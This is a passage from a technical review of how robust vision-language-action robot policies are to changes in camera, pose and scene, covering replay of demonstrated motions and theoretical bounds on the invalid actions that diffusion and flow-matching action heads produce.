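These experiments show that a policy can learn to handle a change that its training data include. Fei and colleagues make a broader claim, that diverse training explains why $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST are more robust than other policies. These two policies lost less from sensor noise than any of the others, which supports the claim, but the camera results do not support it. $\pi_0$ scored 15.8% and $\pi_0$-FAST 66.4%, although the two belong to the same family and, as Fei and colleagues describe them, differ mainly in the action head. NORA and OpenVLA also learned from a large collection of demonstrations from many robots, and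 they scored 4.0% and 1.1%. OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on OpenVLA, scored 59.7%. Diversity may contribute to robustness, but it can't account for gaps this large between policies with similar data. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to train the same network on narrow and varied datasets of equal size.

### Scores in 2026

Several newer policies score much higher without any training on altered scenes. *Leap-VLA* (2026), *PLaW-VLA* (2026), *RoboSeed* (2026), *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) report results by type of change. The table compares these results, in percent, with the 2025 scores on the same final benchmark.

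| Policy or source | Total | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, from Fei and colleagues | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, from Fei and colleagues | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 72.7 | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| *RoboSeed* | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | 82.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 97.6 | 81.9 |
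| *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* | 89.6 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 94.3 |

Starting pose shows the greatest improvement. None of the policies in Fei and colleagues' study reached 50% on it, and the best newer policy scores 85.5%, according to its developers. Policies also differ in their weak points. *Leap-VLA* has nearly the same total score as OpenVLA-OFT but does far better with new cameras and starting poses and far worse with new lighting and backgrounds. These differences don't show in the total score, but they matter a lot when choosing a policy for a particular room.

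*StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a policy that receives a demonstration as part of its input. The policy scored 23.5 points higher than a similar one under camera changes, but only 0.1 higher under layout changes. Its developers attribute the small layout gain to the spatial relations in the demonstration no longer matching the scene. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised a policy's total from 73.2% to 77.3% by letting it reuse internal computations from earlier successes.

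Small differences between these totals mean little, because research groups don't all give their policies the same instructions. For every change except rewording, the released software adds technical labels, such as the camera setting, to the end of the instruction. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), which reports 78.4%, follows this official procedure, while *Flex-π* removes the labels. The labels could lower the score of a policy that is sensitive to the wording of its instruction.

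The 84.6% total reported for $\pi_{0.5}$ has the same problem. *Flex-π* notes that $\pi_{0.5}$'s developers have published no LIBERO-Plus results, so the figure must come from another group's run and may depend on which instructions that group used.

Random variation is a smaller concern. The official test runs each altered task only once, so it cannot show whether a policy would succeed at that task again, but the totals average over thousands of rollouts. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) repeated the whole test three times, and for one policy, Cosmos Policy, the scores for each type of change had standard deviations below 0.7 points. The paper also leaves the rewording test out of its robustness average.

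### A second benchmark, and some real robots

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides a check in a different simulator, with 28 tasks for one or two arms and 19 kinds of change. It compares $\pi_{0.5}$ with ACT, a much smaller policy trained from scratch on the benchmark's demonstrations. Changes in appearance lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average, but $\pi_{0.5}$'s by 8% with one arm and 10% with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ benefits from its larger vision network and earlier training on web images.

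The language results again show that robustness can be misleading. Paraphrasing the instruction changed ACT's success by less than 1%, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the words. The two-armed version of $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 64% of its usual success with a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction, 88% with an instruction for another task and 91% with random words. These losses show that it uses the instruction, which makes it look less robust than ACT.

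Randomising the initial poses hurt both policies, especially with two arms, where success fell by 41% for ACT and 51% for $\pi_{0.5}$. This supports the finding that position is a persistent weakness. But $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged only 21% success on the one-armed tasks and 13% on the two-armed ones before anything changed. Its training may have been inadequate, so its results are a poor guide to how a well-trained $\pi_{0.5}$ would perform.

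Morgan and colleagues also repeated five tasks on a real robot, using only ACT. Simulated success explained about half the variation in real success ($R^2=0.49$). The relative effect of each change carried over better, differing by 12 percentage points on average. They didn't move the camera or change the arm's starting pose in the real-robot tests, so the experiment doesn't test the two changes that lower success most in LIBERO-Plus.

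The supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a real robot picks up cookies. Success was 66.7% without changes, 26.7% with a new camera view and 40.0% with a new starting pose. A new background also lowered success to 26.7%, although it was the least harmful change in simulation. Scores at each of the three difficulty levels come in steps of 20 points, which suggests five rollouts per level, or about fifteen per type of change. With so few rollouts, the order of the changes could easily be due to chance. Simulated textures may also be a poor substitute for real ones, but the experiment is too small to show which explanation is right.

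## What a policy does at the edge of its training workspace

The success rates in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus don't show where the arm went when it missed a moved object. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this on a real robot by moving a cup between and beyond its training positions and comparing the robot's motions with the demonstrations.

### Three edges

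The "edge of the workspace" can mean the limit of the demonstrated region (where objects stood in the training data), the camera's field of view, or the arm's reach. An object outside the demonstrated region may still be visible and easy to reach, so a good policy should pick it up. If the object is out of view, the robot has to look for it first. If it is out of reach, the robot must move its base or leave the object alone.

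Reach depends on more than distance. *PhysV2A* (2026), which turns videos into robot motions, defines a motion as reachable only if the arm can follow it through a continuous series of joint angles that stay clear of the joints' limits. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the margin is

$$m(q)=\min_r \frac{\min(q_r-q_r^{\min},\ q_r^{\max}-q_r)}{q_r^{\max}-q_r^{\min}},$$

where $q_r$ is the angle of joint $r$. A joint that turns from −90° to 90° has a margin of 0.5 at its centre and about 0.06 at 80°. The joint with the smallest margin sets the value for the whole arm. *DexSynRefine* (2026) reports that a standard method for converting gripper positions into joint angles often drove a joint to its limit even when the target was within reach.

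Tests often mix these edges. In Singh and Kanjilal's displacement test, for example, the largest moves put some objects out of the arm's reach. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found the highest chance of success for objects about half a metre from the robot's base, and suggests that reach may be the reason. In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026), a four-legged robot with an arm didn't reliably turn its body when a cube left the camera's view. It also sometimes moved its body too little, so the target was at the limit of the arm's reach when the arm started moving.

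### Thirty cup positions

He et al. trained a Diffusion Policy (Chi et al.) to grasp a cup using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They recorded one demonstration at each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions around an empty square, so the policy never had to choose between two correct ways of grasping the cup in the same position.

The researchers then ran four kinds of test:

- They placed the cup between training positions.
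- They moved it slowly through the empty square, from one training position to another.
- They moved it slowly out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it in a training position but changed the image, for example by adding a hammer, casting shadows, or replacing the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

He et al. report that the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training motions in every test. A policy with a general grasping skill should instead blend neighbouring motions when the cup stands between two training positions. He et al. expected such a policy to get gradually worse as the cup moved away, and to behave erratically when shown a cat.

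### Measuring replay

To compare motions, He and colleagues needed a measure of how closely a new path follows an old one. Let $\tau^{(r)}$ be the path the policy produces, $\tau^{(1)}$ the nearest training path and $\tau^{(2)}$ the second nearest. The function $s$ gives the average distance between matched points on two paths. The distance $s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})$ is hard to interpret alone, because one centimetre is small if the demonstrations are ten centimetres apart and large if they are two centimetres apart. Dividing by the gap between the two training paths solves this. The ratio is 0 for an exact copy and 0.5 for a path halfway between them. Subtracting it from 1 gives the similarity score:

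$$S = 1-\frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}.$$

Suppose the two nearest training paths are 6 centimetres apart on average, and the new path runs 0.6 centimetres from the nearer one. Then $S = 1-0.6/6 = 0.9$, which suggests replay. A path halfway between them would score 0.5. A path 9 centimetres from the nearer one would score −0.5, so it would resemble neither.

The score can stay high despite small corrections. If the arm copies a demonstration but shifts by 2 centimetres during the last fifth of the path, the average distance is 0.4 centimetres and $S$ is still 0.93. Yet a 2-centimetre error was enough to cause many failures with Allada and colleagues' lookup controller. The score also doesn't measure whether the grasp succeeds, so a useless motion scores high if it matches a demonstration.

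With the cup in its training positions, $S$ was close to 1. When the cup stood between those positions, the path closely matched one of the four neighbouring demonstrations. The policy therefore used its cameras to choose a motion but didn't noticeably adapt it. With distracting images, most matches were to a single training path, and He and colleagues conclude that the policy falls back on one or two familiar motions when it doesn't recognise the scene. The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera probably still showed the real scene.

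Replay can look erratic. An arm that reaches past a visible cup and grasps at air may be copying a demonstration in which the cup stood at that spot. The policy also makes a new selection with each chunk, so if two demonstrations match the scene about equally well, it could follow one for half a second and then switch to the other. The arm would change course even though each piece of its motion resembled a demonstration. Such switches are a plausible consequence of replay, but He and colleagues did not measure them.

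The experiment provides little evidence for or against Soh and Lim's explanation, which concerns invalid motions between separate modes. It used only one demonstration per position, so there was little opportunity for such motions to appear.

### A lookup table that can refuse

If the policy only recalls motions, a much simpler program should do the same job. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An encoder network turns the two camera images and the gripper's pose into a short list of numbers. During training, the encoder learns to give similar numbers to altered copies of the same moment and different numbers to other moments. ALT then stores the numbers for every moment in the demonstrations.

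At run time, ALT encodes the current observation and finds the most similar stored moment. If the similarity is at least a threshold $\gamma$, the robot continues the demonstration from there. Otherwise, ALT flags the observation as out-of-distribution and the robot carries out a safe fallback behaviour, an option a Diffusion Policy lacks.

The lookup table ALT and the Diffusion Policy both completed every rollout with the cup in its training positions. ALT took about 0.009 seconds to choose a motion, while the Diffusion Policy took 2.65 seconds and used more than a hundred times as much memory. A lookup table is therefore enough for familiar positions, though these results don't show that the Diffusion Policy works like one.

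The OOD flag depends heavily on the threshold $\gamma$. He et al. tested seven altered scenes with the cup still in a training position. A version of ALT without the gripper's pose flagged all seven at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.75$, it flagged two and found the correct demonstration in the other five. The stricter setting would stop the robot in several scenes where the familiar motion still fits. The test did not cover the more dangerous case for a lookup table, where the scene looks familiar but the cup has moved.

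### Does replay disappear with more data?

The cup experiment used a small policy with no language model, trained from scratch on one task. He et al. acknowledge that their results may not hold for larger datasets, and their toy experiments suggest that they won't. They trained a diffusion network with about 9.5 million parameters to generate points along the outline of a star. After training on 20 points, it mostly reproduced those points. After training on 100,000, it filled in the whole outline. With other shapes, it could also fill the gaps between a few points if they were close together.

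In *DemoGen*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) found signs of similar blending in a simulated robot. They trained a diffusion policy to press a button and tested it with the button in 441 positions across a 30 by 40 centimetre area. With one demonstration, the policy succeeded in a patch around the demonstrated position. With nine demonstrations spread across the table, it succeeded over an area much more than nine times as large. A lookup table with nine motions should cover about nine such patches at most, so this policy probably blended motions to some extent.

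Adding many more demonstrations near the middle hardly extended the outer edge of the area where the policy succeeded. The policy could fill gaps between examples but did poorly beyond them. The area shrank when a smaller button required the arm to be more precise. Xue and colleagues found the same dependence on demonstrated positions in small real-robot tests, with five trials at each position. Their policies are much smaller than VLA policies, and the one tested in simulation receives 3D point clouds instead of ordinary images.

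### Larger policies on a real robot

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared three larger policies with the smaller policy ACT on ALOHA, a two-armed robot. The larger policies were $\pi_0$, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, a diffusion-based VLA policy with a billion parameters. The table gives success rates in percent, first with objects in familiar positions and then with their positions and orientations randomised.

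| Task | $\pi_0$ | ACT | OpenVLA-OFT | RDT-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a dish | 87 → 85 | 86 → 36 | 29 → 15 | 27 → 14 |
| Put a sponge in a pot | 83 → 80 | 85 → 32 | 23 → 11 | 24 → 12 |
| Unzip a bag | 67 → 56 | 22 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 1 |
| Fold shorts | 52 → 46 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

$\pi_0$ clearly did better than a lookup table that replays demonstrated motions would if each motion worked at only one position. ACT's large drop is closer to what such a table would produce. The two policies learned each task from the same demonstrations, so $\pi_0$'s earlier training on many robots probably helped, although the networks also differ in other ways.

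The test may not have reached the edge of the demonstrated region. Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the objects' positions in the demonstrations, so many of the random test positions may have been close to a training example. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the paper gives 50 rollouts per test, which should produce only even percentages, but many of the reported rates are odd numbers.

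In about 80% of rollouts, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B moved the gripper to roughly the right place but then missed the grasp through a small misalignment, which doesn't look like a return to an old position. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in simulation. A fine-tuned $\pi_0$ brought its gripper close to the correct object in 84.5% of rollouts but completed the task in only 30.4%. Those tests changed the objects and instructions, so the result doesn't show how well $\pi_0$ handles new positions.

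### When $\pi_0$ does fail completely

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from $\pi_0$ when they trained it on less varied positions. They recorded 300 demonstrations of a robot putting a pen in a holder, with the table always 80 centimetres high and the holder always in the same place. $\pi_0$ then succeeded in all 30 rollouts at that height and in none of 30 with the table at either 72 or 90 centimetres. It also failed every time the holder was 5 or 10 centimetres from its training position.

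To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues shifted the arm-position reading that $\pi_0$ received to compensate for the new table height. Success returned to 30 out of 30 at both heights. The images showed the same scene as before, so the policy had evidently linked its motions to the arm's absolute position. This is strong evidence for a form of replay in a large policy, triggered by the robot's own state.

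Removing the arm-position input had a similar effect. Without it, $\pi_0$ succeeded in all 30 rollouts at 72 centimetres and in 17 of 30 at 90. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, it succeeded in 29 of 30 at 90 centimetres and in 58% of rollouts with the holder moved. When Zhao and colleagues also removed the overhead camera, it succeeded in all of them. As with the wrist camera in LIBERO-Plus, the close-up views probably still resembled the training images when the overhead view did not.

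The improved policy may still be replaying motions. It outputs movements relative to the gripper's current pose, so the same close-up view can trigger the same relative movement at any table height. The score from He et al. compares positions in space, so it would count the result as a new path. Replay is harmful when it ties a motion to a fixed location, but tying the motion to an object can make replay useful.

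Varied demonstrations alone did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained another version with the arm-position input on table heights from 75 to 84 centimetres. It still succeeded in only 12% of rollouts at 72 and 90 centimetres, which are 3 and 6 centimetres outside that range.

### Distance from the training data

Few experiments relate real-robot success to distance from the demonstrations. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) does so for four policies on a low-cost arm, using a ball in ten positions. In the smallest training set (12 demonstrations), the nearest training ball was 60 millimetres from the hardest position and 9 millimetres from the easiest. Success was 22% at the hardest position and 45% at the easiest. Across all ten, success tended to fall with distance ($\rho=-0.63$, $p=0.053$), but this could be chance. With 200 demonstrations, every position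 had a training example nearby and the relationship disappeared. The hardest position was also at the edge of the camera's view, so it isn't clear whether the difficulty came from the camera view or the distance from training examples.

*Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026) found a sharper decline in a 0.8-billion-parameter policy. No version succeeded more than 3 times in 20 after the object was moved 5 centimetres, and none succeeded after it was moved 10. The arm reached the object in 70–85% of rollouts before the move and in 5–10% after the 10-centimetre move. The paper cautions that these distances can't show whether the policy memorised the layout or had some other control failure.

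*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) measures distance relative to the object, by comparing the gripper's offset from the target with the offsets in the demonstrations. This is a better measure for a policy that acts relative to what its wrist camera sees, because moving the object and the gripper together doesn't change the offset.

There appears to be no published count of how often VLA policies exceed joint limits near the edge of the arm's reach. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) lists actions beyond the arm's physical workspace among the main causes of its policy's failures. *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026) studies physical validity, but measures it as clearance from obstacles. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) tested policies on arms with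 locked joints, restricted joints or extra friction. Friction lowered success even though the arm could still complete the tasks, so a failure under altered joints does not necessarily mean the motion was impossible.

Counting joint-limit violations would help test the replay account. The demonstrators' motions were possible on the real arm, so an exact copy from the same starting pose should be too. Frequent violations from familiar starting poses would therefore mean that the policy was producing motions that were not in the demonstrations.

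### When the robot should do nothing

If an instruction refers to an object that isn't there, the robot should usually stay still. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) tested this on a small real arm as part of a benchmark of spatial instructions. They fine-tuned several policies on 1,200 demonstrations and ran the full set of tests on three of them: $\pi_{0.5}$, MolmoAct2 and a version of GR00T-N1.7.

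The policies could carry out most of the required motions. In matched scenes, they succeeded in 82–89% of rollouts when the instruction named the target directly, but in only 42–61% when they had to identify it from a new combination of familiar objects and spatial descriptions. The next table gives results for tests in which any movement counted as a failure, with 20 rollouts per policy in each row. The figure for the object description is derived from the reported totals.

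| Instruction | Why no movement is needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a given number of objects in the bowl | The number is already correct | 80–85% |
| Move an object in a given state, such as upside down | No object is in that state | 0% |
| Move the object at a given place in a row | There is no object at that place | 0% |
| Move an object described by its relation to another | No object fits the description | At most 15% |
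| Place one object beside another | It is already there | 75–95% |

The policies seem to have learned to stay still for certain kinds of instruction, whether or not this was correct, so the two high scores don't show that they understood the scene. When the object in the last row did need to move, success fell to 5–15%. In the benchmark's tests of new counting instructions, all 150 rollouts failed, and in 148 of them the robot didn't act.

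The zeros resemble LIBERO-PRO's missing-object trial and have the same limitation, since the training data contained no examples of these no-movement scenes. Replay also doesn't easily explain why the policies stayed still when given counting instructions. They may have copied the brief pauses that can occur at the start of a demonstration, but the benchmark did not test this.

Another result is harder to reconcile with strict replay. In every demonstration with a juggling ball, the robot put the ball in the bowl. When Tien-Smith and colleagues asked the three policies to place it beside another object instead, none defaulted to the bowl, although they didn't always put the ball in the right place.

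## Why smooth generators produce invalid actions between valid ones

He et al. recorded only one way to grasp the cup at each position, so their policy never had to choose between two correct motions. Soh and Lim prove that a policy that uses two separate ways of acting correctly will sometimes produce a physically invalid action between them, however much data it learned from. The proof covers action heads that turn latent noise into actions smoothly, as flow matching and diffusion do.

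### Two ways around a kitchen island

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a microwave on the far side of a kitchen island. It can go left or right, and each side offers many slightly different safe paths, which form two groups, or modes. Any path between the two groups runs into the island. An "action" here means a whole chunk, long enough to take the robot past the island.

The argument has three premises:

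- The latent noise is connected. Any draw can turn into any other through a series of tiny changes, and every value along the way is also a possible draw. Gaussian noise has this property.
- The action head is continuous, so a tiny change in the noise makes only a tiny change in the path.
- The policy covers both modes. At least one draw leads left and at least one leads right.

As a draw that leads left changes gradually into one that leads right, the path shifts from one side of the island to the other without jumping, so some draw along the way produces a path through the island. Paths very close to that one also hit the island, so a small region of noise around this draw produces collisions. Gaussian noise has some chance of landing in any such region, so the probability of an invalid action is greater than zero. Soh and Lim call the draws that produce invalid actions the seam.

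Some diffusion heads add fresh noise at every refinement step. The proof still applies to them, because one can treat all the noise used for a chunk as a single larger draw.

More data or a bigger network can't eliminate invalid actions while all three premises hold. But this first result shows only that their probability is above zero, and it could be as low as one in a billion.

### How large the seam must be

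A second result gives a minimum size, which depends on two quantities. The first, $W$, is half the smallest distance between two modes. Soh and Lim assume that every action outside a mode but within $W$ of it is invalid. The second, $L$, is the steepness of the action head, meaning the most that the action can change per unit of change in the noise. Their ratio,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{W}{L},$$

is the shortest distance in noise over which the head can cross half the gap. Suppose the closest left and right paths are 1 metre apart, so $W$ is 0.5 metres. If one unit of noise can shift the path by at most 5 metres, then $L=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

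When two modes are equally likely, the arrangement that produces the fewest invalid actions cuts the noise space in half with a flat boundary, so that draws on one side lead left and draws on the other lead right. The path has to shift by $2W$ across the boundary but can't shift faster than $L$ allows, so a strip of noise at least $2\varepsilon$ wide must produce invalid actions. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this strip contains every draw within 0.1 of the boundary, about 8% of all draws.

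The general proof extends this idea to $M$ modes. The noise regions that lead to different modes must be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, so each region has a surrounding layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ that doesn't overlap with any other layer. Every draw in these layers gives an invalid action. A standard result about Gaussian noise, the isoperimetric inequality, sets a minimum probability for each layer. Adding the layers together gives

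$$H \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\varepsilon\big)-p_i\Big]-q(R).$$

Here $H$ is the probability of an invalid action, $p_i$ is the probability of mode $i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The steepness limit $L$ only has to hold for draws within a distance $R$ of zero, and $q(R)$ corrects for the draws outside it. (Strictly, $p_i$ also counts only draws within $R$.)

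If the limit holds everywhere, the correction disappears. With $M$ equally likely modes, each $p_i$ equals $(1-H)/M$, and rearranging gives

$$H \ge 1-M\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1/M)-\varepsilon\big).$$

This formula produces the following minimum rates of invalid actions.

| $\varepsilon = W/L$ | Two modes | Four modes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

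A steeper head lowers the minimum rate of invalid actions. In the island example, doubling $L$ from 5 to 10 halves $\varepsilon$, and the rate for two modes falls from 8% to 4%. Using one mode less often also lowers the minimum. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 0.7% if the robot goes right only 1% of the time, and zero if it never goes right. A smooth head therefore has to trade variety against safety. Soh and Lim suggest avoiding this trade-off by choosing a discrete mode before generating the motion.

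They illustrated the bound with a toy experiment in which each action was a point on a plane and the safe points formed horizontal strips separated by forbidden gaps. They trained small flow-matching and diffusion networks only on safe points, spread evenly over the strips, then drew a million samples for each setting. The share of invalid samples rose roughly in line with the number of strips. It also grew with $W$ divided by the estimated steepness, as the bound predicts.

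The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such errors even when every training example is valid. Its error rates don't apply to robots, since the networks received no images and generated only two numbers. The error count also includes points that landed just outside a strip, along with crossings between modes.

### Tight tolerances

Invalid actions can also arise without separate modes. In Soh and Lim's version of a task where a robot grips a mug from the side, seven numbers describe the gripper's position and orientation. The gripper can approach from any angle around the mug and at a range of heights, so the grasp can vary freely in two directions but has to be almost exact in the other five.

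Let $d$ be the number of dimensions of the action, $k$ the number of free directions, and $\delta$ the tolerance in the remaining ones. The valid actions form a thin tube around the set of ideal grasps, and the tube's volume shrinks in proportion to $\delta^{d-k}$. The chance of landing inside it can't exceed its volume times the highest probability density there. To keep the failure rate at or below $\eta$, the policy therefore needs a peak density of at least

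$$p_{\max} \ge \frac{1-\eta}{C}\,\delta^{-(d-k)},$$

where $C$ depends on the shape of the ideal set. If $d-k=2$, a tolerance ten times tighter requires 100 times the density. For the mug, where $d-k=5$, it requires 100,000 times the density.

The latent noise has limited density, so the action head has to increase that density. It can fold the noise space, so that many separate regions of noise lead to the same actions, or collapse a region into a thin sliver. Without enough folding or collapse, some actions will miss the tube. Soh and Lim call this choice between collapsing, folding and hallucinating the precision trilemma. Each step of an ideal flow-matching head is reversible, so two different draws of noise never give the same action. This means the head can't fold the noise space and has to collapse regions of it instead.

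With several refinement steps, each step has to squeeze less. Suppose the head has to shrink the spread of its actions in some direction to a hundredth of its original width. A single step would have to do all of this, whereas each of ten equal steps only has to shrink the width to 63% of its previous value. If there is a limit to how much one step can squeeze, the minimum number of steps grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so each tenfold tightening of the tolerance $\delta$ adds the same number of steps.

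The mug experiment followed this pattern. Tightening the tolerance sharply increased the share of invalid grasps for both flow matching and diffusion. When the networks used more refinement steps, each step compressed the space less.

A grasp that misses the tolerance by two millimetres counts as physically invalid only because Soh and Lim's validity test can include task-specific requirements.

RDT-1B's small misalignments on the ALOHA robot look like this kind of error. But OpenVLA-OFT, which uses no noise, missed in the same way, so RDT-1B's misses could have another cause.

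### Errors over a whole task

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Soh and Lim define a progress action as one that is physically valid and leaves the goal within reach in the time remaining. A rollout succeeds only if every action is a progress action. If the chance of this is at most $\gamma$ at each of $T$ steps, then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le \gamma^{T}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps, the limit is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, or 37%. Reaching 90% over 100 steps requires about 0.999 per step.

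The 0.99 is the chance of avoiding an error that the robot can't repair in time. A clumsy movement that it can still correct counts as progress, so a policy that recovers well may make many small mistakes and still finish the task. But the 37% limit is optimistic because $\gamma$ describes the most favourable state the robot could be in at each step, and compounding error can push the success rate well below that.

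In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on LIBERO. It succeeded in 95–97% of rollouts on the three suites of shorter tasks but in only 82% on the suite of longer ones. If a long task were two short ones in a row, a 96% chance of success on each would give 92% overall. The further drop to 82% could come from drift into unfamiliar states, or the parts of the long tasks may be harder.

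Longer chunks reduce the number of decisions. If the robot executes 100 actions in chunks of ten, it makes ten decisions, and 99% reliability per chunk gives a success rate of 90%. But a longer chunk is harder to get right. If reliability per chunk is only 90%, the success rate falls to 35%.

Chunk length also affects the risk of hitting the kitchen island. A single command between left and right is usually safe because it drives the robot straight ahead for only a fiftieth of a second. It becomes a problem only if the robot keeps heading for the island until it can no longer turn in time. A long chunk can commit the robot to a collision from the start. Soh and Lim therefore expect an intermediate length to work best, and they consider the usual practice of generating a long chunk but executing only part of it a sensible compromise. They also analyse whether checking candidate plans can make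 up for the errors, which depends on how often the checker accepts a bad plan.

### The guaranteed error may be tiny

The 8% figure for two modes comes from choosing $\varepsilon=0.1$. Soh and Lim don't estimate $W$ or $L$ for any VLA policy, so the true minimum for such a policy could be far lower.

There is a good reason to expect a low value. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, developed the method that Soh and Lim adapt. They calculated how steep a map must be to turn Gaussian noise into two equally likely Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, whose centres are a distance $D$ apart:

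$$L \ge \sigma\,e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

At $D=6\sigma$ the required steepness is about $90\sigma$, and at $D=10\sigma$ it is about $270{,}000\sigma$. Among networks that generate a sample in one pass, one type filled the gap with invalid samples and another lost parts of the distribution. A diffusion model reproduced both clusters without visibly filling the gap.

Salmona and colleagues think the diffusion model succeeded because it applies its network many times. Ten steps that each triple a small difference can multiply it by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, so the complete map can be extremely steep even though each step is gentle. $L$ is the map's steepest slope anywhere, so a head with a large $L$ could vary gently within each mode and change abruptly only at the boundary between modes. Soh and Lim's theorem still holds when $L$ is large, but the error it guarantees may be too small to matter.

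*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) reports that diffusion models frequently generate samples that lie between nearby modes and are absent from the training data. Its one-dimensional experiment used 100 million samples per histogram, enough to reveal very rare errors.

For a head of fixed steepness, the bound predicts more invalid actions when modes are further apart. But training can make a head steeper where it has to separate distant modes, so two grasps a few centimetres apart might produce more invalid actions than two routes around an island.

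Success rates in familiar scenes provide a rough check. $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in about 3% of standard LIBERO rollouts. If each rollout contained one decision with an 8% chance of an unrecoverable error, at least 8% would fail. So in these tasks $\pi_{0.5}$ either seldom covers two separate modes, has an $\varepsilon$ well below 0.1, or usually recovers from the invalid actions.

The theorem doesn't apply to heads that choose between separate tokens. OpenVLA, for example, can switch from a bin that means "left" to one that means "right" without passing through anything in between. A head that chooses several tokens at once could still produce an invalid action by combining the start of a left-hand path with the end of a right-hand one, but that would be a coordination error, which Soh and Lim's argument about continuous noise would not explain.

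### Do policies keep more than one mode?

The theorem also requires the policy to cover both modes. Researchers adopted diffusion heads partly because they expected these heads to do so, but two studies suggest that they often don't.

Pan and colleagues compared flow matching with regression on 28 benchmarks. Both kinds of policy used the same networks, but the regression version received zeros instead of noise. They did about equally well on most tasks, and flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful, which required high precision. Soh and Lim cite this study both as an example of policies dropping modes and as support for their account of refinement steps.

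Pan and colleagues looked for separate modes by drawing many actions from the same observation at moments when more than one action seemed reasonable. In Push-T, where a robot can go around a T-shaped block on either side, every sampled path went to the same side. In a kitchen task and a tool-hanging task, the samples formed a single cluster.

They also had the robot execute the average of 64 sampled actions. If the samples are split between modes, this should fail for the same reason as plain regression. The table gives success rates in percent.

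| Task | One random sample | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97 | 95 |
| Kitchen | 99 | 97 |
| Tool hanging | 80 | 76 |

Averaging did little harm, so the samples can't usually have belonged to widely separated modes.

Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because an observation contains so many numbers that two demonstrations rarely begin from exactly the same one. A policy can therefore learn to go left after one observation and right after a slightly different one, without needing noise to choose a direction. In the kitchen task, regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did.

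The noise then has no seam, but the observations may. If a continuous regression policy moves the robot left from one starting position and right from another, some position between them should produce an action in between. This would be the same topological problem, but Soh and Lim's bound doesn't include it because the bound applies to one fixed state at a time.

The demonstrations in those benchmarks may have contained few real choices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, ruled this out for a version of Push-T in which the robot can turn the block clockwise or counterclockwise. They trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seeds, pairing every demonstration with its mirror image throughout training so that both directions were equally common. On average, each policy used its preferred direction in 97.6% of rollouts, and eight of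 the ten never used the other direction in 50 rollouts. The preferred direction varied between policies, so the task itself did not favour either one.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations, without training a network. With the same number of sampling steps, it used both directions about equally. Diffusion can therefore preserve both modes, and the failure to do so arises during training.

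The trained networks reacted too weakly to the noise. When the noisy input moved from one mode towards the other, their predicted action changed only 5.6% as much as the ideal denoiser's. The networks neglected a mode, which fits the trade-off in Soh and Lim's bound, where a head that isn't steep enough must either neglect a mode or produce invalid actions.

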